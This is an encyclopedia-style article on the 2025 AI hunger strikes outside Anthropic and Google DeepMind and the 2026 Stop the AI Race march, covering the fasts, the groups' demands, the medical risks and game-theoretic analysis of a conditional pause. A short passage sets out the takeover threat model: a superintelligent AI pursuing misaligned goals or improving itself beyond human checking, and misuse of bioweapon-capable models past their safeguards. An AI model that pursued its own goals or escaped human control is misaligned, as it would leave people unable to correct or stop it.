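# The 2025 hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind and the March 2026 Stop the AI Race march

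## The companies, the campaign groups and the call to pause AI

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, as did Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet outside Google DeepMind's in London. They wanted the companies to end what they saw as a race to build ever more powerful AI. On March 21, 2026 Trazzi's group, Stop the AI Race, marched to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The marchers asked the head of each company to promise publicly to pause development if every other major developer did the same.

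### What the companies build

All four companies make large AI models, the programs behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. A training program adjusts the numbers in a network until the model can predict vast amounts of text and other data well. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company says it emphasizes safety research alongside its products. Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet. At the time of the march, Sam Altman ran OpenAI and Elon Musk ran xAI.

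A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but was well behind the frontier three years later. A demand to stop developing frontier models therefore concerns the next generation of systems, and meeting it would leave people with the chatbots they already use.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all of them. *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* (Zhou, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the leading companies trying to reach AGI. People use these terms loosely, though. The campaign group Stop AI's proposal applies "AGI" to any smarter-than-human AI, which includes much of what others call superintelligence.

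### Why some people expect a catastrophe

The best-known argument is that a system far more capable than people might end up with goals that differ from theirs and pursue those goals at their expense, and that by then people might be unable to stop it. Developers train a model and then look at how it behaves, rather than writing its goals line by line. Morgan (2026), in a profile of Reichstadter, retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that is told only to make as many paperclips as possible and does so even if that means eliminating humanity.

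Trazzi stresses the risk of self-improving AI. Futurism quoted him telling reporters at the March 2026 protest that AI able to automate AI research and improve itself could cause human extinction. The worry is that each generation of models would help build the next faster than anyone could check it. Reichstadter has also pointed to misuse, telling Zhou that if a company released a model capable of designing biological weapons, somebody would find a way around its safeguards.

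People inside the industry have said similar things. Zhou quotes OpenAI's warning from February 2023 that "a misaligned superintelligent AGI could cause grievous harm to the world", and Musk's remark the same year that advanced AI had a "nontrivial" chance of destroying civilization. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in a post that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post was viewed more than 150 million times, according to Fortune (2026).

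Zhou's article also quotes Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, who disagreed about the timing. He thought that a future AI might be dangerous because it could outwit people, but that existing systems did not work well enough to do so. This objection weakens as models improve, and it leaves open whether a much more capable system would be safe. No one can measure the probability of catastrophe. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, by a Stop AI organizer, cites polls of AI experts that put the chance of extinction from AGI at 14 to 30 percent. Such polls are evidence that many people who know the technology share the fear, but much weaker evidence about the size of the risk.

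### The letter and the statement of 2023

The call for a pause is older than any of the groups in this campaign. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, a nonprofit called the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Musk, who by the March 2026 march was running one of the companies the marchers asked to pause. Morgan writes that the big companies carried on at full speed after the letter.

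In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, left Google to warn about the technology. Weeks later the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed a one-sentence statement from another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety. The statement said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

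Signing committed the company heads to very little. The sentence proposes no specific measures, and all three went on building frontier models without contradicting it. But signing let the protesters cite the company heads' own acknowledgement of the risk. Reichstadter complained in The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) that Anthropic was "building technology that their CEO acknowledges puts my life at risk".

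### PauseAI, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), the open letter inspired the group's name, and the Future of Life Institute has since become its largest single funder. PauseAI wants an international treaty to enforce a halt to the development of the most advanced general-purpose AI until people know how to keep it safe and under control.

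PauseAI tries to achieve its goal by influencing elected politicians. Da Rui and Fournes explain this strategy most fully in their 2026 essay *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They argue that politicians who privately accept the danger do nothing because no voters are pressing them. Their example is Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who agreed with PauseAI at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. They see protest as a way to show politicians how many people care, so they think it should look orderly and mainstream. PauseAI's code of conduct forbids violence and requires volunteers to obey the law.

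PauseAI US is a separate organization led by Holly Elmore. In 2026 the international body, PauseAI, announced a break with Elmore's leadership. One reason given in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* is that PauseAI condemns attacks on people's character. The rule about obeying the law had caused an earlier split. Reichstadter and another volunteer, Sam Kirchner, wanted to use civil disobedience, meaning open and nonviolent law-breaking for a political end. Elmore refused, and told Goldman that she "kicked them out."

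In 2024 the two men founded Stop AI in San Francisco. Its members blocked the entrances of OpenAI's offices and at times chained doors shut. They were also hostile to people who shared most of their fears. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* recounts how a Stop AI protester climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference in February 2025 and called the speaker, who chaired the trust that helps govern Anthropic, a murderer. (Effective altruism is a charitable movement that pays for much of the research on AI safety.)

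Stop AI disagreed with PauseAI about goals as well as methods. In *Day 16 Hunger Strike*, an interview during the fast, Reichstadter said that PauseAI would allow superintelligence once someone can build it safely, while Stop AI considers it too dangerous ever to build. Stop AI therefore asks governments for a permanent ban.

The organizer who wrote about the barricades expected them to show worried people that they too could act, and hoped to win "legal freedom to keep blocking OpenAI's entrances". But in 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old Stop AI organizer, over a blockade at OpenAI. According to the Israeli news site ynet (2026), the jurors did not accept that fear of superhuman AI justified breaking the law. Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) is correct only about jail after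 a conviction, since Reichstadter had already spent time in the county jail while awaiting trial.

Stop the AI Race, Trazzi's group, began with a narrower request. In its invitation to the March 2026 march, Stop The AI Race (2026) asked each chief executive to commit publicly to a conditional pause, under which the company would stop developing frontier models if every other lab in the world credibly did so, with independent auditors to check. Trazzi, in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, insists that a chief executive who "expects" to do something has not committed to it. The organizers published their route in advance and promised a nonviolent march. Trazzi has since turned to government as well, with a march to demand that San Francisco's mayor and supervisors enforce a pause within the city.

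Members of both Stop AI and PauseAI joined the Stop the AI Race march in March 2026, even though their organizations disagree about whether anyone should ever build the technology.

### PauseAI's protest at Google DeepMind

PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters on June 30, 2025, before the hunger strike there began. It called the protest its biggest yet and had expected more than 100 people. The protest was about Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises about testing advanced models. On March 25, 2025, it opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without publishing any information about safety tests.

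PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* describes what followed. Google's head of product for Gemini explained that the release was "experimental". A safety report published on April 16 did not mention outside testers. On April 28 Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not name them. When *Fortune* asked directly whether the British government's AI Security Institute had taken part, Google did not answer.

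PauseAI accused Google of breaking two of the commitments, and its case is stronger on the second. The first is to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google said it had tested the model before release, and PauseAI itself alleged only a breach of the spirit of this commitment. The second is to explain how, if at all, outside bodies such as governments take part in the assessment. The record supports PauseAI on this charge, because Google had been asked for an explanation and had given none.

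The protesters' demands were correspondingly modest. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) called on the company to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to say which outside bodies had tested each model and when. The ultimate goal was still a moratorium on frontier development, but people could agree that a company should keep its commitments without believing that AI might cause extinction, which probably helped the complaint spread. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of violating its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Days later, Trazzi sat outside the same company to make a much larger demand.

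### The three who fasted

Reichstadter was 45 in September 2025, a father of two who had owned a jewelry business in Florida. He had also fasted in April 2022, going 14 days without food to try to make the mayor of Miami-Dade County declare a climate emergency. That June he spent 28 hours on top of the Frederick Douglass Memorial Bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. He told Morgan that he first worried about AI in college, and that the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 made the fear concrete. Zhou says Reichstadter moved to San Francisco in 2022. Morgan says 2024, which fits better with the founding of Stop AI that year.

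In February 2025 police arrested Reichstadter and two other Stop AI members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. He was no longer a member when he fasted outside Anthropic, and he acted on his own behalf. Morgan reports that he left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, but Stop AI says in a post cited by Goldman that it removed him.

Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, said in his opening statement, *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, that he was there to support Reichstadter. He later released a 22-minute documentary about the protest, announced in *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, so he is both a participant in these events and one of their main chroniclers. There is much less public information about Sheremet. The San Francisco Standard describes him only as another protester, who fasted alongside Trazzi in London and continued after Trazzi stopped.

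### Timeline, August 2025 to March 2026

- August 2025: Reichstadter and Stop AI part ways.
- August 29, 2025: *Fortune* reports the letter from 60 British lawmakers about Google DeepMind.
- September 1, 2025: Reichstadter begins his fast outside Anthropic in San Francisco.
- Early September 2025: Trazzi and Sheremet begin theirs outside Google DeepMind in London.
- September 11, 2025: Trazzi announces that he has stopped, on medical advice.
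- September 30, 2025: Reichstadter ends his fast after 30 days.
- November 2025: an investigator serves Altman with a subpoena on stage, for the trial of Stop AI members who blocked OpenAI's doors. The same month OpenAI locks down its San Francisco offices over fears about Kirchner, whom Stop AI has expelled.
- December 2025: Reichstadter enters San Francisco County Jail, accused of defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.
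- January 2026: at the World Economic Forum in Davos, by the account of Stop The AI Race, Hassabis says he would be open to a conditional pause.
- February 2026: Stop the AI Race puts the same request to Altman, Musk and Amodei and calls a march.
- March 21, 2026: the march goes from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI. Futurism puts the crowd outside Anthropic at nearly 200.

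## Where the fasts took place, how long they lasted and how they ended

Guido Reichstadter ate chicken and pasta for dinner on August 31, 2025, and then took no calories for 30 days. According to The San Francisco Standard, he set up a folding chair and an A-frame sign outside Anthropic's Howard Street offices on September 1. But that was Labor Day, and other accounts suggest he first appeared on September 2. Reichstadter told Business Insider, for *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025), that he delivered a letter for Dario Amodei on the first day of his protest, and Zhou dates that letter to September 2. He probably began fasting on September 1 and sitting outside the next day, which would also explain why press reports differ by a day on how long he had been fasting.

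The Verge reported that he protested from late morning until late afternoon. He kept count of the days on a blackboard and took water, electrolytes and vitamins. Briefly's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week* describes him on the eighth day, hunched in a rollator (a wheeled walking frame with a seat) and drinking from a bottle that a construction worker in the building had given him. The next day he told Wilkins (2025), in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, that he was "holding up okay". Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who had met him at a protest over immigration policy, came to sit with him and said she might start her own fast.

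Reichstadter had fasted for two weeks over climate change in 2022, and he told Business Insider that he had felt able to keep going at the end. In the middle of September 2025, his new fast passed the length of that one.

Reichstadter set no end date. He told Wilkins that he wanted Amodei to stop the work or explain himself in person, and he told the Standard that he would continue until Amodei agreed to meet him. An open-ended fast puts the most pressure on a company when its leaders believe the faster might die. If they don't respond, the faster has to continue into serious danger or drop the condition. Reichstadter stopped on September 30. Futurism, which also gives the length as 30 days, says the fast failed to pause the development of Claude.

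Reichstadter also had a motive that did not depend on Amodei. In *Day 16 Hunger Strike* he said, "I can't live with myself if I let the society sleepwalk into disaster." Someone fasting for that reason can stop when he decides he has done what he could, whatever the company does. The two motives imply different stopping points, and Reichstadter never quite chose between them in his public statements.

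### Why Anthropic

Anthropic was a surprising place for a hunger strike, because many people who worry about AI consider it more careful than its rivals. Wilkins also called it an odd choice at first glance, because Amodei had dismissed AGI as a "marketing term".

Michaël Trazzi gave the fullest defense of the choice in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of debate about AI risk. *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, the post containing his opening statement, links to the comment. Reichstadter told Wilkins that the San Francisco and London fasts were not coordinated beforehand. Trazzi was therefore defending, as a sympathizer, a decision Reichstadter had already made, and Reichstadter may have weighed things differently.

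Trazzi granted that protesting outside the most reckless company would seem to make more sense. He preferred Anthropic partly because he thought that OpenAI, after Stop AI's blockades, would remove Reichstadter sooner than Anthropic would. Reichstadter told Business Insider that he expected to go on trial that September for blocking OpenAI's doors. If the judge's order to stay away from OpenAI already applied by then, he could not lawfully have fasted there.

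This seems to me the wrong place to look for a full explanation, though, since it rules out only OpenAI.

 Google, Meta and xAI also had offices in the Bay Area, and Stop AI had no comparable history with them.

Trazzi's next reason is specific to Anthropic. Many of its employees care about safety, so he expected a man starving at the entrance to cause more argument there than at a company that cared less. He pointed to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans. He thought the two main pressures on Anthropic over the bill were Amazon, one of its big investors, and its own safety-conscious staff. Anthropic first asked for changes to the bill and later told the governor, who vetoed it, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. So the company's position could change, but lawmakers had rewritten the bill in the meantime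 to meet many of Anthropic's objections, so it is hard to know how much the staff contributed. Supporting a bill is also a far smaller step than giving up the company's main work.

Reichstadter was counting on the staff too. On a video call with Denys Sheremet on September 13, he retold the story of Abraham bargaining with God to spare Sodom if it contained ten righteous people. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said, according to the Standard. But people who take the danger seriously and work at Anthropic anyway have usually found a reason to, commonly that if someone is going to build powerful AI, it had better be a careful company. An employee who believes this may be upset to see Reichstadter outside and still go in to work.

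Trazzi also noted that Amodei claimed to have done more than the head of any other AI company to warn the public, and thought it would look inconsistent for him to act against the strike. Business Insider quotes Amodei saying that AI companies have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". His warnings made it hard to dismiss Reichstadter's request for an explanation as a misunderstanding of the technology. They do less to distinguish Anthropic from its rivals, because Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had signed the same statement about extinction. If the most outspoken executive is the first to face a hunger striker, other executives have a reason to say less, a drawback Trazzi did not discuss.

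Wilkins did not think the "marketing term" remark put Anthropic outside the race. Anthropic co-founder Benjamin Mann had predicted AGI as early as 2027 or 2028, and the company had just raised $13 billion.

Trazzi also thought that Reichstadter was much more likely to get a meeting with Anthropic's leaders than with OpenAI's. Nobody fasted outside OpenAI, so the comparison can't be tested, but two weeks into Reichstadter's fast Anthropic had not responded publicly. Finally, Trazzi predicted that one fast would probably lead to others outside other companies. This happened within days, and he was the first to follow, with a fast outside Google DeepMind.

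These are good reasons to expect Anthropic to answer a protest outside its office, but they give much less reason to think the AI race was easiest to stop there.

### Two fasters in London

Trazzi, a 29-year-old from France, began his fast on September 5 outside Google DeepMind's offices in Pancras Square, near King's Cross station. He told Business Insider that he had studied computer science and AI in Paris, then AI safety at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research center that closed in 2024. At the time of the fast, he was making short videos about AI policy.

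Most of his case for Anthropic also applies to DeepMind. Hassabis had spoken publicly about the danger, and Stop AI had no history of arrests at the London office. PauseAI's June protest and the lawmakers' letter in August had also drawn attention to the company's safety promises. DeepMind was a weaker target in one respect, because Hassabis ran a laboratory inside Alphabet and could not commit all of Google on his own, whereas Amodei ran an independent company. This mattered less because Trazzi was asking Hassabis for a public statement about a conditional halt.

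Sheremet, a student, traveled from Amsterdam to join him. Sheremet's statement that "we are in an emergency" echoed Reichstadter's. The best evidence for when Sheremet started is indirect. The web page *Ai Hunger Strike Information Center*, which compiles other people's coverage, reproduces an Associated Press description of a video shot on September 20, his 14th day. He therefore started on September 7, two days after Trazzi, and The Standard's report that the two men began together is slightly wrong.

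During the London fast, Trazzi replied online to a critic who had raised the health risks. He wrote that he was looking after his health, that some medics at King's Cross were willing to help quickly in an emergency, and that he considered the fasts relatively safe given their length so far. He had to stop fasting within days of that reply.

Trazzi announced on X on September 11 that he had stopped fasting. "My hunger strike ends now, but the movement continues," he wrote, adding that the other two were still on strike. A reporter from The Standard learned this from Reichstadter the next day, after going to Howard Street expecting to watch him talk to Trazzi by video.

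### How long Trazzi fasted

Trazzi fasted for seven days, from September 5 to September 11, counting both dates. The Verge also reported seven days. Business Insider reported that he was on his third day at about the time Reichstadter completed a week, which fits this timeline.

Both reports say he stopped for medical reasons after about a week, but they differ on the details. The Standard, summarizing his post, mentioned one fainting episode and the advice of two doctors. The Verge reported two near-fainting episodes and a warning from one doctor.

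The protest outside DeepMind lasted more than two weeks because Sheremet continued it. ThePrint's *An IIT & Berkeley graduate is fasting to stop AI takeover* reports that Sheremet ended his fast on September 23, after 16 days. The London protest, which Trazzi started, could fairly be called a multi-week hunger strike, but it is wrong to say that Trazzi himself went on a "multi-week hunger strike". That more than doubles the length of his fast, and most of the extra days were Sheremet's.

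The difference matters for judging the campaign because Trazzi became its best-known organizer and made the documentary about the fast, so people who hear about it later are likely to hear about it through him. He was also right to stop when doctors told him to, and saying that he fasted for several weeks instead of one hides that decision.

### A fast without a door

The fourth faster, Samuel Shadrach, fasted on a YouTube livestream rather than outside an AI company. He was a 24-year-old from Bengaluru and a graduate of one of India's leading engineering colleges. ThePrint reported that he was on his 13th day in late September and still fasting on a Friday, which must have been September 26, so he began around September 14. He was in touch with the other fasters and conducted the day 16 interview with Reichstadter.

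Shadrach wanted a treaty between the United States and China to pause AI research. In *Day 8 hunger strike protest against superintelligent AI* he said he was open to fasting outside a laboratory if someone could solve his visa and money problems. He put the cost at $20,000. A commenter on *xpostah's Shortform*, where Shadrach posted about the fast, thought that staying away from the laboratories wasted most of the effort. The commenter argued that Anthropic could not pretend to have overlooked Reichstadter, but could easily overlook a livestream or really not know about it.

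According to ThePrint, the comments on Shadrach's channel were more about his health than about AI. On day 12 one viewer told him that the fast wasn't working and that he should stop and find another way. The viewer was probably right that it wasn't influencing the companies, but Shadrach mainly wanted the public's attention. A national news outlet did profile him, though it presented him as the latest in a chain of people inspired by the man outside Anthropic.

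Unlike Reichstadter, he committed to a minimum length, at first seven days and later 18. He said he would not fast to death, though he might consider it if he came to think superintelligence was probably less than a year away. One reader asked why anyone in power would change course for a hunger striker who had ruled out dying. Another answered that the suffering showed how strongly he believed in the danger, which might lead people to look at the arguments. Setting a minimum length gives up most of the pressure that Reichstadter's open-ended condition was meant to create, but it lets the hunger striker stop on a day he has chosen without having failed.

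### The four fasts compared

| Faster and place | Start | End | Days without calories | Reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guido Reichstadter, outside Anthropic, San Francisco | September 1 (last meal August 31) | September 30 | 30 | Futurism gives none; Anthropic had not halted development |
| Michaël Trazzi, outside Google DeepMind, London | September 5 | September 11 | 7 | Fainting or near-fainting, and medical advice |
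| Denys Sheremet, outside Google DeepMind, London | About September 7 | September 23 | 16 | ThePrint gives none |
| Samuel Shadrach, on livestream, India | About September 14 | After September 26 | At least 13 | Still fasting when ThePrint reported; he had promised at least 18 days |

These totals come largely from the fasters themselves. Reporters saw them on particular days, and ThePrint wrote that Shadrach "claims" to be living on water, electrolytes and magnesium. There is no particular reason to doubt the fasters, but the figures are not clinical records, and a difference of a day either way means little.

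### What a long fast does to the body

The body can survive for weeks on its energy reserves, but with increasing harm. The liver's store of carbohydrate runs out within about a day. The body then burns fat, and the liver turns some of the fat into ketones, which the brain can use in place of much of its usual sugar. Wilkins said that on day nine Reichstadter was well within this phase, known as ketosis. Ketosis slows the loss of muscle but does not prevent it, because the body still breaks down protein to make the sugar that some tissues need. The heart shrinks and weakens along with the other muscles.

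In the first days of a fast, the kidneys shed salt and water, blood pressure drops, and a person who stands up may faint. The Spinoff (2024), reporting on a hunger striker in New Zealand who stopped on day 19, says that people feel faint, dizzy and weak after four days, which matches what happened to Trazzi within a week. Fainting on a city pavement is dangerous in itself, and it can also be a sign of a disturbed heart rhythm.

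According to The Spinoff, after two weeks people lose coordination, have a low heart rate, and may become depressed and apathetic. In the third week they may lose their sight or have other neurological problems. After a month organs can fail and the damage can be permanent. One cause of the neurological damage is a lack of thiamine, or vitamin B1, which the brain needs in order to use sugar. Severe deficiency causes confusion, abnormal eye movements and an unsteady walk, and some people never recover fully.

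Confusion and apathy are a particular problem for a hunger striker who has promised to continue until a company responds. The striker has to keep deciding whether to go on, and fasting can impair the judgment this requires.

According to The Spinoff, death is highly likely after 45 days, probably from infection or from the collapse of the heart and circulation. This is consistent with the best-known modern case, in which ten Irish republican prisoners starved themselves to death in 1981 after between 46 and 73 days. Reichstadter fasted for 30 days, about two-thirds as long as the shortest of those fasts. These figures don't show that any length of fast is safe, because people differ in their fat reserves and may have illnesses they don't know about, and a fatal heart rhythm problem can come with little warning. Vitamins and electrolytes don't remove the danger, because they provide no energy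 and the body goes on consuming itself.

Eating again after a long fast can also kill, through a condition called refeeding syndrome. Doctors saw this on a large scale at the end of the Second World War, when some starved prisoners died after their liberators fed them. During the fast, the body's cells lose phosphate, potassium and magnesium, though blood levels may look normal. When the person eats carbohydrate, the body releases insulin, which moves sugar and these minerals into the cells, and blood levels of the minerals can fall steeply. Without enough phosphate, cells cannot produce the energy they need, and the heart and chest muscles may fail. Low potassium and magnesium can cause a fatal heart rhythm. The sugar also uses up the remaining thiamine, so brain damage can begin after the fast is over. The body also retains salt and water, which puts more strain on a weakened heart.

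British clinical guidance treats people as at high risk of this if they have eaten little or nothing for more than ten days, and advises caution after five. By that standard, Trazzi was at some risk when he stopped, and Reichstadter, Sheremet and Shadrach were at considerably greater risk. People need medical supervision after a long fast as much as during it, but by then the protest is over and fewer people are watching.

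## What the strikers asked for, and how it became a conditional pause

Guido Reichstadter and Michaël Trazzi used several of the same sentences in their opening statements but asked for different things. Reichstadter called on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to stop at once, repair the harm they had done, and do everything they could to end the race. His letter to Dario Amodei asked for the same halt or, failing that, a meeting. He told Zhou that Amodei should explain "face-to-face as a human being" why he felt he had the right to endanger society. The San Francisco Standard reported that Reichstadter also wanted Anthropic to use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations.

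In his statement in *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi also urged the company to do everything in its power to stop the race. More concretely, he asked Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do so. Denys Sheremet repeated this request word for word when he joined.

Reichstadter wanted an unconditional halt, while Trazzi wanted a promise of a conditional pause. The Standard reported that both men wanted a halt if other companies paused too, but Reichstadter set no such condition.

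The case for an unconditional halt is mainly moral. If a company's work might kill everyone, it is a poor excuse that its rivals are doing the same, as Reichstadter implied when he asked about Amodei's right to continue. He knew that Anthropic could not end the race by stopping, and told Zhou that he wanted the world's superpowers to agree to prohibit advanced AI. But his demand was easy to turn down. A reader of midian182's *Activists launch hunger strikes outside DeepMind and Anthropic offices*, an article on the technology site TechSpot, asked whether anyone could see the other companies stopping even if Anthropic did. Hassabis could not raise that objection to Trazzi, who was asking him to stop only if the others agreed to stop too.

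### Why the promise is cheap

A worked example in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows the difference. It models two countries deciding whether to pause AI, and two companies face much the same choice. Survival is worth 1 to each side, and control of the technology is worth another 4. The two sides share control equally if both pause or both race, and a side that races alone gets all of it. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys all this value is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both race. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a side's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each side's expected payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Gan chose the numbers for illustration, and the basic argument depends only on their order.

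| What one company gets | Its rival pauses | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| It races | 3.2 | 1.0 |

If both companies race, each gets 1.0. A company that halts unconditionally drops to 0.6 because it gives up its share of control to a rival that carries on, but its halt cuts the chance of catastrophe from 40 to 20 percent. Someone who cares only about survival, as Reichstadter might, would want the company to stop even if nobody followed. An executive who agrees about the danger but also cares about who controls the technology would refuse.

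A conditional promise avoids this disagreement. If the rival won't make the same promise, both companies keep racing and the first company still gets 1.0. If the rival does promise and both keep their word, each gets 2.5. The same reasoning applies to six or seven companies, since no company has to stop until all of them have agreed.

This assumes that the company prefers a joint pause to a joint race. A company that expected to win the race, or thought the danger was slight, might not. Asking for the promise is a way to find out which the company prefers. Refusing was especially awkward for executives who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

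### Why a company might still cheat

Once the pause begins, each company faces the choices in the table again. If its rival is pausing, it gets 3.2 by secretly racing and 2.5 by keeping its word. If it suspects that its rival is cheating, it can expect 1.0 by racing too and 0.6 by pausing. Each company gains by racing whatever the other does, even though both would do better if they both paused than if they both raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies.

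A public promise does not change the numbers in the table. Making one also has a downside for a company that expects to keep it while a rival cheats, because it ends up with 0.6.

The risk of getting caught can make cheating a worse choice than pausing. Suppose a company resumes racing as soon as it catches its rival cheating, so that the cheat ends up with a payoff of 1.0. Cheating then has a lower average payoff than pausing if the chance of getting caught in time is above about 32 percent. Inspectors could therefore be far from perfect and still deter a company that reasons this way. But at 32 percent, a company that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, which is worrying if success could mean uncontrolled superintelligence.

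"In time" is the harder requirement. In Gan's model, a country six months behind needs a year to catch up with a leader that has stopped, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. But if both sides keep adding chips during the pause, a country that starts cheating after one year needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs only 5.7. Inspectors must then work faster, which costs more, and on Gan's assumptions the pause stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months.

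The problem is worse between similar rivals. In the same model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in only 4.4 months. The big American AI companies are probably closer to this case than to Gan's main example, so a pause among them would need quick inspections from the start.

Companies might still restrain each other without a government. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking companies that can each develop AI at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Each company can keep pace with safety research as long as the other does, and threaten to race forever if the other goes faster.

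Whether this threat works depends on how dangerous racing is. When the risk is low, the companies race. When it is high enough, they can sustain restraint, and it no longer makes sense for either company if both race permanently. At intermediate risk, they could settle into either racing or restraint, and neither can bring about restraint just by slowing down, because each needs to expect the other to slow down too. Public promises by chief executives seem most useful here, since they could change what each company expects. The model covers only lost profits, and companies that also cared about other people's deaths would find restraint easier.

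Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy can make restraint harder. If a company's new models stay hidden until it deploys them, it can build a lead before its rival can respond. Another version of Trazzi's request would allow this. In an interview that midian182 quotes, he said he wanted Hassabis to promise not to "release any more frontier models" if the other laboratories stopped releasing them. A company could keep that promise while training ever stronger models for its own use, including the self-improving AI that Trazzi fears most. His opening statement is much better worded because it covers development.

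Companies might gain nothing by cheating on a pause if they are frightened enough of catastrophe. Suppose that, in Gan's example, one company racing alone were as dangerous as two, with a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. Cheating would then be worth 2.2, less than the 2.5 from pausing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result for two states considering a moratorium on superintelligence. If both states think that losing control would be bad enough, a joint pause becomes stable and the remaining obstacle is trust. But they also find that racing is most likely to be the only stable outcome when the rivals are nearly level. The leading AI companies often are, so fear alone may not be enough to keep them to a pause.

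### Samin's objection

Mikhail Samin, a campaigner on AI risk who also opposed the fasts, thought Trazzi was asking for the wrong thing. In an online exchange during the London fast, Samin wrote that it was "vanishingly unlikely" that all the other major companies would agree to halt unless the US government told them to. He thought a statement by Hassabis would help show where DeepMind stood, but that the commitment would never take effect. He suggested instead asking companies to ask the government to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China stopped its own companies.

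Trazzi considered his request reasonable given what Hassabis had already said about safety, and thought DeepMind might grant it. Another participant, who was skeptical of the fasts, called the request a very smart move, arguing that DeepMind would give up almost nothing by agreeing, because the other companies wouldn't agree, and that the campaign would get a major publicity win. Samin replied that this still would not help in practice, because not everyone would halt.

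Trazzi hoped that many company heads would make such statements. If enough of them did, he said in the interview quoted by midian182, the result would be "global coordination around a pause". A promise by Hassabis could then be a first step toward a treaty. Governments would know that the companies had said they could accept a pause, and the companies would find it harder to lobby against one. That is plausible, but somebody would still have to persuade the governments.

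The head of Google had made Samin's point two years before the fasts. Asked about the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, Sundar Pichai said there was no way to do this "effectively without getting governments involved" (Fortune, 2023). In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they were asking for preparation and not yet for a slowdown. Their request was close to the one Samin wanted the companies themselves to make. According to Fortune (2026), the employees sought government help because no company could credibly slow down alone.

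Samin was probably right that the condition would not be met without governments. Chinese and American companies in particular would have little reason to trust each other's promises. His alternative would be worth more, but it was also harder to win, because a government that acted on a company's request could stop that company, whereas an executive who makes Trazzi's promise can keep racing as long as one rival refuses. The campaign could have asked for both, since a company that says it would pause if everyone did has no obvious reason to oppose a rule that makes everyone pause.

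### How to check that everyone has stopped

Most proposals for verifying a pause rely on monitoring computing power, or "compute". Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialized chips in large data centers, and inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can monitor ideas. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), including PauseAI's founder Joep Meindertsma, proposed a global "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent the training of dangerously powerful systems by restricting access to chips. Their proposal combines technical controls on the chips, ways to trace them, and legal rules.

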